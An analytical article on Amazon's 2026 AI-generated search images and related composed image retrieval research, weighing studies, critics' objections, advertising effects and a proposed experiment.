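With equal weights, the striped sofa comes first. If the text has a much higher weight than the photo, a white lamp comes first. A photo weight of 30% puts the white sofa narrowly on top, though addition can't remove the photo's beige. Another search might need a different weight.

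Combining a photo with words works better when the words add something that the photo doesn't contradict. In the 2023 announcement, Amazon's example was a customer who photographs a dishwasher part and types "Frigidaire". Zhu and colleagues tested searches of this kind, with words that described the product in the photo. Adding the words raised the best model's Hits@10 from 79% to 86%. The test didn't include requests to change a product, so it isn't evidence that the system could find the white sofa. Zhu and colleagues also reported weaker results when exact wording matters, as with sizes and part numbers, which could affect searches for dishwasher parts.

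An early alternative was to generate a picture of the changed product and search with that. *I Want This Product but Different* (Tautkute and Trzciński, 2021) describes SynthTriplet-GAN, a system that generates the picture from a photo and a written change. A furniture version, given a photo of a sofa and a request for it in white, would generate a picture of the white sofa and then look for real sofas like it. Amazon's 2026 generator also produces a picture to search with, but starts from words alone.

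During training, SynthTriplet-GAN compares its generated picture with the original photo and with the real product that the shopper wanted. The part of the training that concerns search uses this penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\; d(\text{generated}, \text{wanted})^2 - d(\text{generated}, \text{original})^2 + m\right)$$

Here, *d* is the distance between two embeddings, and *m* is a margin. The penalty is zero only if the generated picture is closer to the wanted product than to the original photo by at least *m*. A system that copied the original photo would therefore do badly.

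The researchers tested it on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photos paired with changes that people described in writing. The right product appeared in the first ten results (Hits@10) in 28.0% of searches for tops, 22.6% for dresses and 20.5% for shirts. VAL, a competing method that generated no picture, scored 27.5%, 22.5% and 22.4%, so drawing the product made little difference to how often the search succeeded. The picture did let users see how the software had interpreted their request, so if it showed the right shirt but the results didn't, they could tell that their wording probably wasn't the problem.

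Newer systems use a single model to turn the photo and the words together into one embedding, so the model can learn that "white" should replace the beige in the photo. Walmart has deployed such a system for part of its live visual search traffic, according to *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026).

In most earlier training data for this task, one product counted as right and all others as equally wrong. But if a shopper wants a grey velvet three-seater, a plain grey three-seater is a better result than a velvet armchair. Gupta and colleagues had an AI model write the changes and grade about 3.5 million pairs of searches and products on a four-step scale from exact to irrelevant. They then trained the search model to place products with better grades closer to the query.

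On searches that asked for a written change, a model trained only on plain similarity searches scored 0.30 for finding exact or nearly exact products in the first five results. Training on both similarity searches and searches with written changes raised the score to 0.58. The same AI model graded the training data and the test, so some of this gain may reflect its particular judgments.

On FashionIQ, an outside benchmark, the Walmart system had a Hits@10 of 56.8% after further training on it, compared with an average of about 24% for SynthTriplet-GAN. Even without that training, the Walmart system reached 30.4%.

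Amazon researchers have worked on the same approach. Huynh, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued in *CoLLM* that simple ways of mixing embeddings miss much of the relationship between a photo and a requested change, and used a large language model to process both. Two of these researchers, Jinyu Yang and Son Tran, had worked on Amazon's weighted-sum system the year before. Amazon hasn't disclosed which method its app uses now.

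FashionIQ scores can be too high, because some of its searches don't need both the photo and the words. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) gives the example of a request for "the same product", which a search by photo alone can solve. Another request, for something yellow and striped with shorter sleeves, needed both. One model ranked the right item first with the photo and the words, 188th with only the words and 3,724th with only the photo.

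The scores can also be too low. Huynh and colleagues pointed out that the benchmark accepts only one product per request, even though several may fit, so a system can lose points for finding a shirt that matches the request.

Search systems still often keep the wrong features of the photo. *FIRE-CIR* (2026) addresses this by checking the results after the search. It generates questions about each candidate, which for the sofa might include "Is it white?", and reorders the list based on the answers. This could move the striped sofa down without anyone having to find the perfect weight.

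### Filters, collages and shortcuts

Visual Suggestions are picture filters that appear while someone types a broad search such as "flannel shirt". Shopifreaks' *Amazon sees a 70% increase in visual searches* (2024) described them as thumbnails with labels such as "long sleeve" and "checkered".

Amazon has never made clear whether the thumbnails in Visual Suggestions are photos of real products. It called them "descriptive image suggestions" in its 2024 post and "descriptive visual filters" in its 2026 post. Retail Dive wrote in 2024 that the tool displays products, but this was the reporter's paraphrase. The thumbnails seem likely to be real photos, since Amazon described its new search images as AI-generated but didn't describe Visual Suggestions that way.

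eBay had a "more like this" button years before Amazon did. *Visual Search at eBay* (2017) explains that it used the listing's photos to start a new search, along with details such as the category, and reports that engagement had increased by 65% since the feature became available.

Amazon suggests its button for a shopper who loves a dress but wants it in another length or with sleeves. Photo-plus-text search suits this request better, because the shopper can't mention sleeves when tapping the button, and the dresses most similar to a sleeveless one are usually sleeveless. The button may still help if Amazon deliberately varies the results.

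After tapping a "Shop by style" collage, shoppers can swipe between styles, buy the items or look for similar ones. Amazon hasn't said whether every garment in a collage is a real product or how it chooses the items, which also matters to advertisers who want their products included.

The lock-screen widget only saves time, since the shopper doesn't have to unlock the phone and find the app first.

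### The growth figures

PPC Land's report on the June launch cited several growth figures for Amazon's visual search, all from Amazon, including a 70% rise in searches and a 13% rise in Lens engagement. The 70% figure is from the October 2024 post and covers searches worldwide. The Chain Store Age article *Amazon continues Google competition with launch of new visual search features* attributed that figure to Mita Mahadevan, Amazon's director of visual search and search relevance.

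Amazon wrote that the rise in searches came "as customers use these new features", but the figure covered a year and Amazon had introduced the features only in recent months. Some of the growth may have come from people using the ordinary photo search more often. The number of searches also doesn't measure how many shoppers found what they wanted, since someone who photographs the same lamp four times because the results are bad adds four searches.

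In a November 2025 post, Amazon credited the launch of Lens Live with a 13% increase in "engagement in Amazon Lens". Amazon didn't define engagement, which could mean opening the camera, tapping a product or spending more time in the tool. A camera that starts searching by itself could raise some of these numbers without helping anyone buy a product. The post came 11 weeks after the launch, as the holidays approached, and Amazon didn't say whether it had compared similar customers with and without Lens Live or only compared use before and after the launch.

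Other Amazon figures suggest that photo search is popular. In the March 2025 guide, Amazon reported tens of millions of Lens users a month, over 50% more customers than a year earlier, and more than twice as many photo searches. In November it wrote that photo searches had more than doubled "since 2023", a longer period, so the two statements can't show whether growth sped up or slowed. None of these figures separates Circle to Search or photo-plus-text search from the rest of Lens, and they all predate the generated search images.

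## The arguments for and against generated search images

Almost everyone who wrote about the image generator accepted that shoppers often can't name what they want. Ben Schoon called the feature "one of the dumbest uses of AI yet" in the headline of 9to5Google's *Amazon now generates images of fake products*, but even he thought that helping these shoppers was a good idea. The dispute is over whether a shop should do this by generating images of products that nobody sells.

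### Recognising what you can't name

Amazon's case starts from the idea that shoppers can recognise things they can't name. A shopper who can't think of the term "cowl neck" may still spot the right collar in a row of pictures. Amazon wrote that the feature "bridges imagination with product discovery". The shopper's words no longer have to match the seller's, and if "draped collar" produces an image of something like a scarf, the shopper can reword the search before any results appear.

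In the Shopifreaks article *Amazon launches real-time AI images as you type in the search bar* (2026), Paul Drecksler, who founded the e-commerce newsletter, listed the feature's bad reviews and then disagreed with them. He found the feature "quite innovative and helpful". He complained that AI chatbots write long answers before they understand the request, when they could ask a question or two first. A row of pictures under the search bar works much like such a question, and the shopper can answer with a tap. Drecksler also admitted that he doesn't know all the words for styles of clothing and furniture.

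Kurt Knutsson, who wrote the Fox News article, thought the feature would help people who "know the vibe but not the vocabulary". Some of his examples make a better case for it than Amazon's do. If a shopper doesn't know the word "rattan", an ordinary search engine could help by treating "woven" and "rattan" as related. But Knutsson also imagined someone who wants a coastal-looking couch that isn't too beachy. No trade term describes that, and no seller would put it in a title. The image model's interpretation of "too beachy" is a guess, but the shopper can at least see it in the images.

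Amazon's other main argument, which its PR team made to Android Central, is that the picture illustrates the search and doesn't offer a product. On this view, a shopper who types "round blue and cream rug" doesn't feel cheated if no rug fits the phrase exactly, and shouldn't feel cheated if no rug matches a picture of that phrase.

Drecksler accepted this argument because of the labels in the app, which he thought could hardly be more obvious. He acknowledged, though, that written labels don't work for everyone, since by one estimate a fifth of US adults are functionally illiterate. But those adults may also benefit most from searching with pictures.

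PYMNTS defended the feature on commercial grounds, arguing that people often start to want a thing when they see it. Its chief executive, Karen Webster, wrote that she had gone shopping for a blue blazer and bought a pink skirt instead after seeing it.

The skirt in Webster's story was for sale, but a generated picture can make someone want a skirt that no seller has. The shop has then created demand it can't satisfy. The story is a good argument for showing shoppers pictures, but it favours real photographs at least as much as generated ones. Thurrott's *Amazon Search Will Now Generate AI Images of Products* disagreed with PYMNTS, doubting that showing people fake products could drive sales. Neither outlet had any sales data from the feature.

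### Useful for some searches

Some writers fall between the two camps and think the images' usefulness depends on the search. Android Authority's *Amazon's new AI search shows imaginary items first* (2026) found the idea logical for people who can picture a product but don't know what it's called, and expected them to be frustrated if the real clothes weren't as good as a preview they loved. It suggested waiting for reports from users. *Amazon Adds AI-Generated Product Images to Search, Raising Questions About Consumer Trust* (2026), from the sellers' trade site EcomCrew, similarly expected the pictures to help with niche styles and complex textures but thought them unnecessary for basic daily searches.

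A shopper who searches for something basic, such as "blue T-shirt", learns nothing new from a generated picture of one. The shopper already knows what a blue T-shirt looks like and uses the same words for it as sellers do.

If this view is right, the feature's value depends heavily on when the pictures appear. The best test is whether the shopper doesn't know the word for what they want, though that is harder to tell from a search than whether looks matter. The visual-intent classifiers in Amazon's job ad don't quite test for this, since looks also matter to someone buying a blue T-shirt, who already knows what to call it. A long description in everyday language, such as "couch with woven side panels", is a decent clue that the shopper lacks the word. Amazon's example of "rug" suggests that the company also shows the pictures for simple searches.

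### Why not show real photographs?

Schoon's main objection is that people go to Amazon to buy physical products, and the store already has millions of photos of them. He would have minded less if AI had searched those photos and shown the best ones as the shopper typed. Nickolas Diaz of Android Central also objected to the generated images, not to AI in the search bar itself. He thought the issue was authenticity, and would have accepted the feature if it had worked like Visual Suggestions, which he understood to show real products. He liked "Shop by style" because he took it to group real items.

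Their alternative is technically possible, because embeddings can match typed words to product photos. If a shopper typed "shirt with a draped collar", the app could show a few photos of shirts that have one. The shopper would tap the closest match and see more like it. This would give shoppers who don't know the name of a style the same help as generated images, using photos of real products.

Defenders of generated pictures need to explain what these pictures add. One possible answer is that a generated picture can combine everything the shopper typed, even if the software can't find a single photo that shows it all. That would help if a search by words misses the right product in the catalogue, but not if no such product exists.

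Another possible answer is fairness between sellers, although Amazon hasn't made this argument. A real photo under the search bar would give one seller a prime position before the search had begun, and thousands of others would object. A generated picture would avoid this problem because it belongs to no seller. But Amazon has already put some kind of picture in that part of the app. PYMNTS's *Amazon Weighs Merging AI Chat Into Its Main Search Bar* reports that the company told The Information it had added thumbnail images to its autocomplete suggestions.

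### The item that isn't there

The critics also expect shoppers to look for the item in the picture. Schoon predicted confusion among customers who "suddenly cannot find a product" like the one Amazon had just shown them. TechCrunch, as quoted by Shopifreaks, called the approach "somewhat bananas" for a retailer. It said customers might expect tapping the image to lead to the exact dress and be disappointed when it wasn't available.

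According to EcomCrew, one reason to expect this is that Amazon has spent two decades teaching shoppers that a picture in its app is a photo of something they can buy. A customer who sketches a lamp for a shop assistant doesn't expect the shop to have that exact lamp. But in Amazon's app, the shop itself creates the picture, makes it look like a product photo, and displays it where people shop. That makes the picture easier to mistake for an offer, even if Amazon only means to illustrate the search.

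Diaz pointed out that a shopper's description changes the AI's interpretation of the product, not necessarily the product itself. This matters more as the description gets longer. Suppose a shop has 10,000 rugs, of which 1,000 are round, 50 of those are blue and cream, and two of those have a braided edge. The generated picture looks just as finished when two rugs fit the description as when 1,000 do, so the shopper can't tell from it that they are describing something rare. A row of real photos would start to repeat or not match the description.

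PPC Land gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a terracotta linen sofa with clean, angular legs. If a shopper taps the picture and sees only loose matches, the results fall short of what the shopper expected from the picture. PPC Land argued that adding more AI can't fix this because the expectation is based on a made-up sofa.

Amazon could reduce the gap between the generated pictures and the products in stock. It could guide the image model with products that sellers have, an approach its job ad mentions. It could also run the product search before showing a picture, and drop any picture without a close match. Both would take more computing, and Amazon hasn't said that it does either.

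Jason Weisberger of the blog Boing Boing worried more about Amazon's store as a whole than about any single image. In *Amazon uses AI to invent products you can't buy*, Weisberger (2026) complained that Amazon already has plenty of fake, mislabelled or duplicate listings, as well as misleading photos. He thought the last thing it needed was a perfect-looking product that nobody sells.

Joe Foley thought the feature made some sense for shoppers who don't know what a material is called, but he shared Weisberger's concern. In Creative Bloq's *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people out* (2026), he reported that some sellers had complained about AI-generated images appearing automatically on their listings. One said the pictures didn't show what the products really looked like.

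Those complaints are about a different use of AI, but they weaken Amazon's defence of this one. The defence depends on keeping generated illustrations under the search bar and real photos on the listings. Knutsson's advice to treat the generated picture as a sketch and check the listing photos depends on this too. If AI has also made or altered the listing photos, the shopper has nothing reliable to check the sketch against.

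### Pictures that nobody asked for

Schoon called the feature "wildly wasteful in terms of the use of AI resources". He gave no figures, but his concern is plausible because the pictures change with each added word. The app may generate several sets for a shopper who types a long description and then taps one picture or none. It may also show pictures to shoppers who already know exactly what they want.

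Part of this objection is to having the feature on by default. Google's earlier button used no computing power on people who had no use for an image, but people had to know about it and think of pressing it. Foley similarly wrote that opt-in features tend to fail if nobody asked for them.

Whether the pictures are wasteful also depends on what they replace. Drecksler complained that chatbots waste computing on long answers to questions they have misunderstood. A small picture that spares the shopper a few failed searches or a long exchange with an AI assistant offsets some of the computing used to make it, but all of that computing is extra if the shopper would have found the product anyway.

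Foley also suspected that Amazon wants to make AI-generated pictures seem normal because it sells AI image generation to advertisers. PPC Land offered a more ordinary explanation, that Amazon wants to keep people from starting their product searches on Google, which in July 2025 had reported 65% annual growth in visual searches. Both are guesses about Amazon's motives, and the feature could help or fail shoppers under either one.

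### Who gets seen

Sellers and advertisers, meanwhile, are concerned about whose products appear after a shopper taps an image. Amazon sells some of the positions in its search results. *Explaining Sponsored Products* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a seller picks items to promote, chooses which keywords or products to target, and bids for the space. The seller pays when someone clicks.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* that Amazon's advertising revenue has grown from $2.95 billion in 2016 to $78 billion a year. Search accounts for nearly 70% of the company's US advertising revenue, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon test of AI-generated search overviews could reshape discovery*. When the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook searched Amazon for 50 products, an average of 54% of the first 25 results were paid placements. Adding a brand name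 to the search lowered the share only to 44%.

Before the image generator launched, the newsletter article *Amazon Is About to Merge Rufus With Its Search Bar?* reported that nearly 60% of US customers' searches on Amazon begin with an autocomplete selection. A shopper who taps a text suggestion such as "flannel shirt women plus size" still searches for a phrase that sellers can bid on, whereas tapping a picture starts an image search. PPC Land warned that if shoppers increasingly search with pictures, keyword bids will have less to do with how people shop.

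The effect on adverts depends on details that Amazon hasn't disclosed. If the app keeps the typed words after a shopper taps a generated image, it can match adverts to them as before. If it drops the words, it could still place adverts against similar products, since sellers can already choose products as targets. Amazon didn't mention adverts in its announcement, so sellers don't know whether their existing campaigns cover these searches.

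They also don't know whether Amazon will sell space among the suggestions themselves, though its record suggests it might. PPC Land noted that Amazon began charging for "sponsored prompts", a newer advertising format, in March 2026. Existing campaigns are also automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping, according to Search Engine Land. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) presented the new assistant to advertisers on June 11, eight days after the image generator launched.

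A row of AI-generated images is an awkward place for an advert. If a sponsored photo of a real rug appeared there, it might show the only rug in the row that the shopper could buy. That position would be valuable to the seller, but shoppers would find it much harder to tell illustrations from products for sale.

The question of how Amazon selects products applies more directly to "Shop by style", because its collages lead to pages of items to buy. PPC Land noted that Amazon hadn't disclosed whether paying for adverts helps a product get included. My Amazon Guy's *Amazon Search Bar AI Image Feature Creates New Friction* reported that the clothes in the collages are real products, but didn't explain how Amazon picks them.

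On August 31, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sued Amazon, alleging that it had misled advertisers about the pricing and auctions of its sponsored adverts. Amazon (2026) called the suit misguided, denied that advertisers had suffered any harm, and wrote that the average cost per click of its Sponsored Products search adverts had stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation. The suit isn't about generated search images, but it gives sellers another reason to want written rules for the new feature.

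Much of the other advice to sellers is inference. EcomCrew reasoned that a product that looks very different from the tapped picture may lose the click, however good its listing is. That follows from how similarity search works, but EcomCrew left out that it can also help sellers. A seller who never wrote "cowl neck" in the title can now gain a customer whom a keyword search would have sent elsewhere.

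The same article reported that Amazon had no immediate plans to go beyond clothing and home goods, though Amazon promised in its announcement to add more categories over time.

The marketing agency beBOLD Digital concluded in *Amazon's New AI Search Turns Words Into Instant Product Images* that sellers need better photos, accurate titles, strong bullet points, keywords and detailed product attributes. This is standard advice for selling on Amazon, and the agency sells help with it. The agency also listed beauty as an affected category, though the feature didn't cover beauty products at launch. Better photos are probably worth having anyway, but neither beBOLD Digital nor My Amazon Guy presented data showing that the generated images had changed any seller's traffic.

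The trade press paid less attention to the details that the image model adds by itself. If it tends to put medallions on round rugs, for example, sellers of medallion rugs will get more visits from shoppers who never asked for a medallion. Nobody would have paid for that advantage, and sellers would have trouble detecting it because Amazon doesn't publish the pictures that shoppers tap.

### Three questions of fact

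Part of the disagreement is about what a shop ought to do. Someone who thinks that a retailer should never display goods it can't supply could hold that view even if the pictures worked perfectly. And Amazon could answer most of the sellers' questions tomorrow by publishing its rules. The rest of the dispute depends on three questions that evidence could settle:

1. **Do generated pictures find products better?** Amazon's side needs them to beat two rivals. One is a search using the shopper's own words, and the other is Schoon's alternative, a row of real photographs. If the pictures beat the words but not the photographs, the vocabulary gap is a good reason to show images and a poor reason to invent them.
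2. **Do they mislead or disappoint shoppers?** A shopper may take the picture for a real product, which a clear label could prevent. A shopper may also understand perfectly well that the dress is imaginary, want it anyway, and like the real dresses less after seeing it. A label does nothing about that.
3. **What do they cost to make?** Schoon's charge of waste depends on the energy and money that each picture takes, on how many pictures the app generates for every one that a shopper taps, and on whether Amazon reuses them.

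## Whether generated pictures find products better than words or real photographs

Amazon hasn't published any comparison of its generated search images with an ordinary search. The closest thing to one is an experiment on collections of photos. In *GenIR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which a searcher describes a target image, looks at a picture that an AI model generates from the description, and revises the words. Each time, the system also uses the generated picture to search the collection. Shoppers do much the same thing when they add words in Amazon's app until the picture looks right.

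### Ten rounds of describing a photo

The searcher in most of these tests was Gemma 3, a Google AI model that can interpret images and text. It could see the target photo, which was always in the collection. In one example, the target showed a giraffe beside a man, but the first generated picture had two giraffes. Gemma rewrote the description to mention a giraffe's head near a man's face. By the tenth round, it had added that the giraffe was lowering its head and that the man wore glasses and an orange shirt.

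Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. With verbal feedback, the system asks questions about the target and adds the answers to the search. With real-photo feedback, the searcher sees the top-ranked photo and describes how it differs from the target. With GenIR, the searcher sees the generated picture instead.

Verbal feedback can mislead even when every answer is true. In an example from ChatIR, an earlier question-based system, the question was whether a motorcyclist was wearing a hat. The answer was "no", although he was wearing a helmet, which would have been a much better clue.

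On 50,000 everyday photos, GenIR's Hits@10 rose from 89.7% at the first query to 98.0% after ten rounds, while verbal feedback from Gemma and real-photo feedback both reached about 92%. GenIR's lead was much larger on specialised collections. It scored 73% on more than a million clothing images, compared with 50% for the next best method, and 70% compared with 52% on 70,000 portraits.

The clothing result is the most encouraging for Amazon because the collection is large and many items differ only in small details.

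### The picture did more as a query than as feedback

Yang and colleagues attributed the improvement to feedback. They argued that a generated picture shows searchers how the system has understood their words, so they know what to correct. But their figures for the 50,000 everyday photos suggest a different explanation.

| What the system searched with | First query | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
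|---|---|---|---|
| ChatIR's questions and answers | 60.6% | 72.1% | 73.6% |
| Words revised after Gemma's questions | – | 90.0% | about 92% |
| Words revised after seeing a real photo | – | 90.7% | about 92% |
| Words revised after seeing a generated picture | 74.5% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| The generated picture itself | 89.7% | 96.9% | 98.0% |

At the first query, before the searcher had any feedback, searching with the generated picture already did 15 percentage points better than searching with the words that produced it. Gemma's descriptions also got no better from seeing generated pictures than from the other kinds of feedback, and after five rounds they were slightly worse as text searches. Most of GenIR's advantage therefore seems to come from turning the words into a picture before searching.

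However, the picture may not account for all of the 15-point gap. Yang and colleagues named BLIP-2 as the encoder for searches by picture but didn't name the one for searches by text. If the text searches used a weaker encoder, that would explain part of the gap.

If the picture mainly helps as a query, the software could generate it, search with it and display only the real products it finds. That would answer Schoon's main objection, that Amazon shows people things they can't buy. Generating the picture would still use computing power, and shoppers would lose the chance to reject a bad one.

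### Why the real photo stopped helping

On the portraits, the clothing and a second set of everyday photos, real-photo feedback at first worked better than verbal feedback, but it levelled off after two to four rounds and verbal feedback eventually overtook it. Yang and colleagues suggested that the search gets stuck in a "local minimum", where each correction changes the result only slightly.

Suppose the target is a round blue and cream rug with a braided edge, and the search returns a similar rug with a fringe. The searcher adds "braided edge". If the fringed rug is still the closest match, it comes up again, and the searcher has no new mistake to correct. A generated picture can show the braided edge straight away because it isn't limited to what is in the collection, so the searcher can move on to correcting the shade of blue.

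This is a good argument against showing one real photo, but the critics of Amazon's feature want a row of them, which GenIR didn't test. With eight different rugs on the screen, the shopper might spot the braided edge on one and tap it.

### A searcher with no vocabulary gap

Gemma could view the target throughout the search and write a paragraph about it, while most people type only a few words into a shopping app. Its training text had also probably taught it terms such as "cowl neck" and "rattan". The experiment therefore didn't test the problem Amazon built its feature to solve, which is that shoppers may not know the words for what they want.

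The collection also always contained the target. Librarians and search researchers call this a known-item search. Yang and colleagues explicitly left out exploratory searches, in which the searcher has never seen the thing they are looking for. For example, someone who wants a coastal-looking couch that isn't too beachy may have no particular couch in mind. Because the target always existed, the experiment couldn't measure what happens when the generated picture shows something that nobody sells.

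Shopping is easier than Gemma's task in one respect, because a shopper may be happy with any of a dozen rugs, while the experiment counted only one photo as correct.

In the study's only human check, one annotator compared 100 generated pictures with their targets and judged 86 of them useful for improving the description. The pictures came from the ninth round, when they were at their best. The annotator could see the target, but Yang and colleagues acknowledged that real people often start with only a vague mental image, which may change as they search.

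### Words and pictures through the same encoder

Two other studies from 2025 used the same encoder for words and pictures, which makes the comparison fairer. They got opposite results.

*VisRet* (Wu, Wan and Chang, 2025) found that searching with generated pictures worked better than searching with words. Many of its searches were long questions about wildlife, such as whether the willet or the grey-tailed tattler has striped flight feathers. Answering that requires a photo that shows the feathers. For the willet, the first suitable photo ranked 104th when the system searched with the original words and first when it used a generated picture.

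The measure was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant images appear near the top of the first ten results. If only one image is relevant, the score is 1 when that image ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and about 0.29 when it ranks tenth. With CLIP, a widely used encoder for images and text, the average score over four collections was 0.29 for the original words, 0.33 for words that a language model had rewritten to emphasise the important features, and 0.40 for generated pictures.

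The test favoured pictures somewhat. In two of the four collections, Wu and colleagues kept only difficult searches, where the original words had never put a correct image first. Almost any other method would look good on such searches. But pictures also beat the rewritten words on the other two collections, by 0.43 to 0.36 and 0.63 to 0.58, so the selection doesn't explain the whole gain.

Wu and colleagues think pictures help because encoders often capture the concepts in a sentence but not how they fit together. "A blue rug with a cream border" and "a cream rug with a blue border" contain the same concepts, but a picture makes the difference obvious.

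The second study, *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved* (Khan, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), covered 15 image collections, including cars, food, flowers and textures. Most of its searches used the name of a category to find every image in that category. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when correct images rank above incorrect ones. CLIP and SigLIP are encoders that handle both words and pictures.

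| Search | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Category name, words only | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Category name, generated pictures only | 41.4 | 49.0 |
| Category name, words and pictures | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| Description without the name, words only | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| Description without the name, words and pictures | 43.6 | 48.2 |

Replacing the name with generated pictures lowered results by about 21 points with either encoder. Adding pictures to the words improved results only after the researchers used a separate encoder to compare images and trained the system to balance words and pictures. When they gave CLIP's word and picture scores equal weight, the result was 56.4, worse than with the words alone.

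The generated pictures hurt the results most when the image model missed the defining feature. For "hammerhead shark", it left out the hammer-shaped head, and the results shifted towards similar-looking animals. The pictures helped most when a name was easy to confuse with another, as with "pig" and "guinea pig".

The two studies tested different kinds of searches. A category name such as "hammerhead shark" already gives the encoder nearly all the information it needs, so a picture mostly adds chances for error. A long description of a bird's pose or markings is harder for the encoder to handle as text, so a picture can help more. In shopping, "blue T-shirt" is like the category name, and "couch with woven side panels" is like the long description. This evidence supports the writers who expected the pictures to help only with some searches.

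### What the missing word is worth

Khan and colleagues' searches without category names are the best available measurement of the vocabulary gap. The researchers had a language model describe each category without naming it, much as a shopper might describe rattan without knowing the word. The pink primrose, for example, became a flower with deep pink petals and a bright yellow centre.

With CLIP, searches that used a description instead of the product's name scored 25.5 points lower, and adding generated pictures to the description recovered 6.4 of those points. With SigLIP, the drop was about the same, and the pictures recovered 3.6 points. The pictures helped people who don't know a product's name, but they closed only about a quarter of the gap at best.

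Text search might do better if a language model supplied the word the shopper is missing. If a shopper types "couch with woven side panels", the model could suggest "rattan couch", and the app could search for that as well. Khan and colleagues didn't test this, and a wrong guess would make the results worse. But it would take less computation than generating images, and any fair test of Amazon's feature should include it.

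In tests, five real photos of the right category worked about 11.6% better as search queries than generated pictures did. In a shop, though, somebody first has to find the right photo, so this doesn't help a shopper who sees only unsuitable ones. If the row of photos includes the right kind of couch, tapping that photo should give better results than tapping a generated picture.

### Better image models, and keeping the words

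In Wu and colleagues' study, the results depended heavily on the image model. On questions that compare two species, the average score with CLIP was 0.57 for pictures from the best model, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 at high quality, and 0.41 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Words rewritten by a language model scored 0.52, higher than pictures from four of the seven image generators and settings tested.

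This is a problem for a live search bar, where the model has to work fast, though newer models are likely to do better at the same speed. The choice of model mattered much less for everyday photos, where GenIR's Hits@10 after five rounds stayed between 94.6% and 96.9% across five image models.

Wu and colleagues normally generated three pictures for each search and merged the results, but a single picture scored almost as well.

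Search systems can combine words and pictures. In *DIR-TIR*, Zhen and Zeng (2025) built a system that asks the searcher questions, generates pictures, and asks how they differ from the target. It then fills a list of ten results from a search by words and a search by picture. Taking seven results from the word search and three from the picture search worked best. An AI model again played the searcher and could see the target.

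If that carries over to shopping, it's another reason for Amazon to keep using the typed words after a shopper taps a picture.

### Tests with products

Very little of this research involves products for sale. One exception is *Generative Prompting for Complex Product Retrieval* (Xi, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which added AI-generated visual prompts to long, complicated product searches. Its method beat the best earlier ones across various product categories on Amazon-C4, a dataset for such searches.

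That result supports generating visual details from a shopper's words. But the system matched the expanded search to the products' written information and didn't need product images, so the result doesn't show that a generated picture can find products by their photos. The shopper also didn't have to see or choose a picture.

The shopping app Glance generates images of its users in new outfits, then searches more than 12 million products for similar clothes. Pradeep M, Pallod and colleagues (2025) explained in *LookSync* that the clothes in these images often have no exact match in any shop. Amazon has the same problem once a shopper taps a generated picture.

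Glance, which depends on matching generated pictures to products, turns the pictures back into words before it searches. A language model describes each garment, for example as a charcoal grey polo shirt with long sleeves, and CLIP compares the description with the product photos. A language model then reorders the best candidates by how closely they resemble the generated image.

Five people rated the matches on a scale from 1 to 5. With CLIP, their average ratings ranged from 2.56 to 4.18, depending on the rater and on whether the clothes were for men or women. Pradeep M and colleagues described the scores as consistently above 3.5, but four of the ten averages were clearly below that, and the overall average was about 3.4. The matches were decent, given that the clothes in the generated pictures may not exist. The researchers didn't check whether a plain text search would have found equally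 good matches.

### What happened when people used it

The most useful evidence from real users is more than two years old. In *GenQuery*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked 16 designers to collect ideas for two posters. The designers used a tool similar to Pinterest for one poster and the GenQuery tool for the other. GenQuery let them change an image with AI and search with the result, and suggested more specific search terms.

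On a seven-point scale, the designers rated their satisfaction with the results 0.94 points higher with GenQuery than with the ordinary tool, and the diversity of the ideas they found 1.5 points higher. They made an average of 3.7 text searches with GenQuery and 12.8 with the ordinary tool. About a third of their searches by image started from a generated picture.

However, participants saved an average of 9.8 designs with GenQuery and 12.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half of what they saved was generated images, which can serve as inspiration for a poster, but a shopper needs a product that exists.

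The designers who knew exactly what they wanted had the most trouble. One kept regenerating a picture of a hiker because the legs were missing, and became more focused on fixing the picture than on searching. Designers with vaguer ideas were more willing to search with an imperfect picture. In GenIR, the model Gemma had an exact target and worked without the frustration a person might feel, so GenIR's results probably overstate how well people with a clear picture in mind would do.

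The study can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the suggested search terms because GenQuery changed several things at once. But it suggests that generated pictures are better suited to browsing than to searching for a particular item.

### When the listing photos are AI-made too

Some sellers' photos are AI-generated, and search software may favour them. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) describes a test in which search models ranked AI-generated images above real photos for the same text search. The researchers used equal numbers of both and required the generated images to have nearly the same content as the real ones, because otherwise the models could have preferred the generated images simply because they matched the search text better.

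In a shop, a bias like this would reward a seller who replaced a real photo with a generated one, even if the product stayed the same. Searching with a generated picture could make the bias worse, since the query and the AI-made listing photo might share the same polished look. Khan and colleagues' work hints at this. They found that similarity scores between two generated pictures followed a different pattern from those between a generated picture and a real photo, and they had to adjust their training to allow for it. Neither study tested shopping searches that start from a generated picture, so the size of the effect on Amazon is unknown.

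Amazon could check this by making an AI version of each product's ordinary photo, with the same visible details, and comparing how high the two rank.

### A test that would decide it

Amazon could settle most of this with a live experiment. It would randomly divide shoppers into three groups and keep each person in the same group for several weeks:

- **Words only.** The search bar suggests text, including trade terms that fit the description, such as "rattan".
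- **Real photographs.** The bar shows a varied row of product photos that fit the typed words. Amazon has some practice at this, since Retail Dive described Visual Suggestions as letting shoppers pick the image that fits best.
- **Generated pictures.** The bar shows AI images, as it does now.

The group shown generated pictures and the group shown real photographs should see the same number of images, at the same size and loading speed. After a tap, both should get the same encoder, ranking rules and adverts. Otherwise, the generated pictures might do better only because the search behind them was better.

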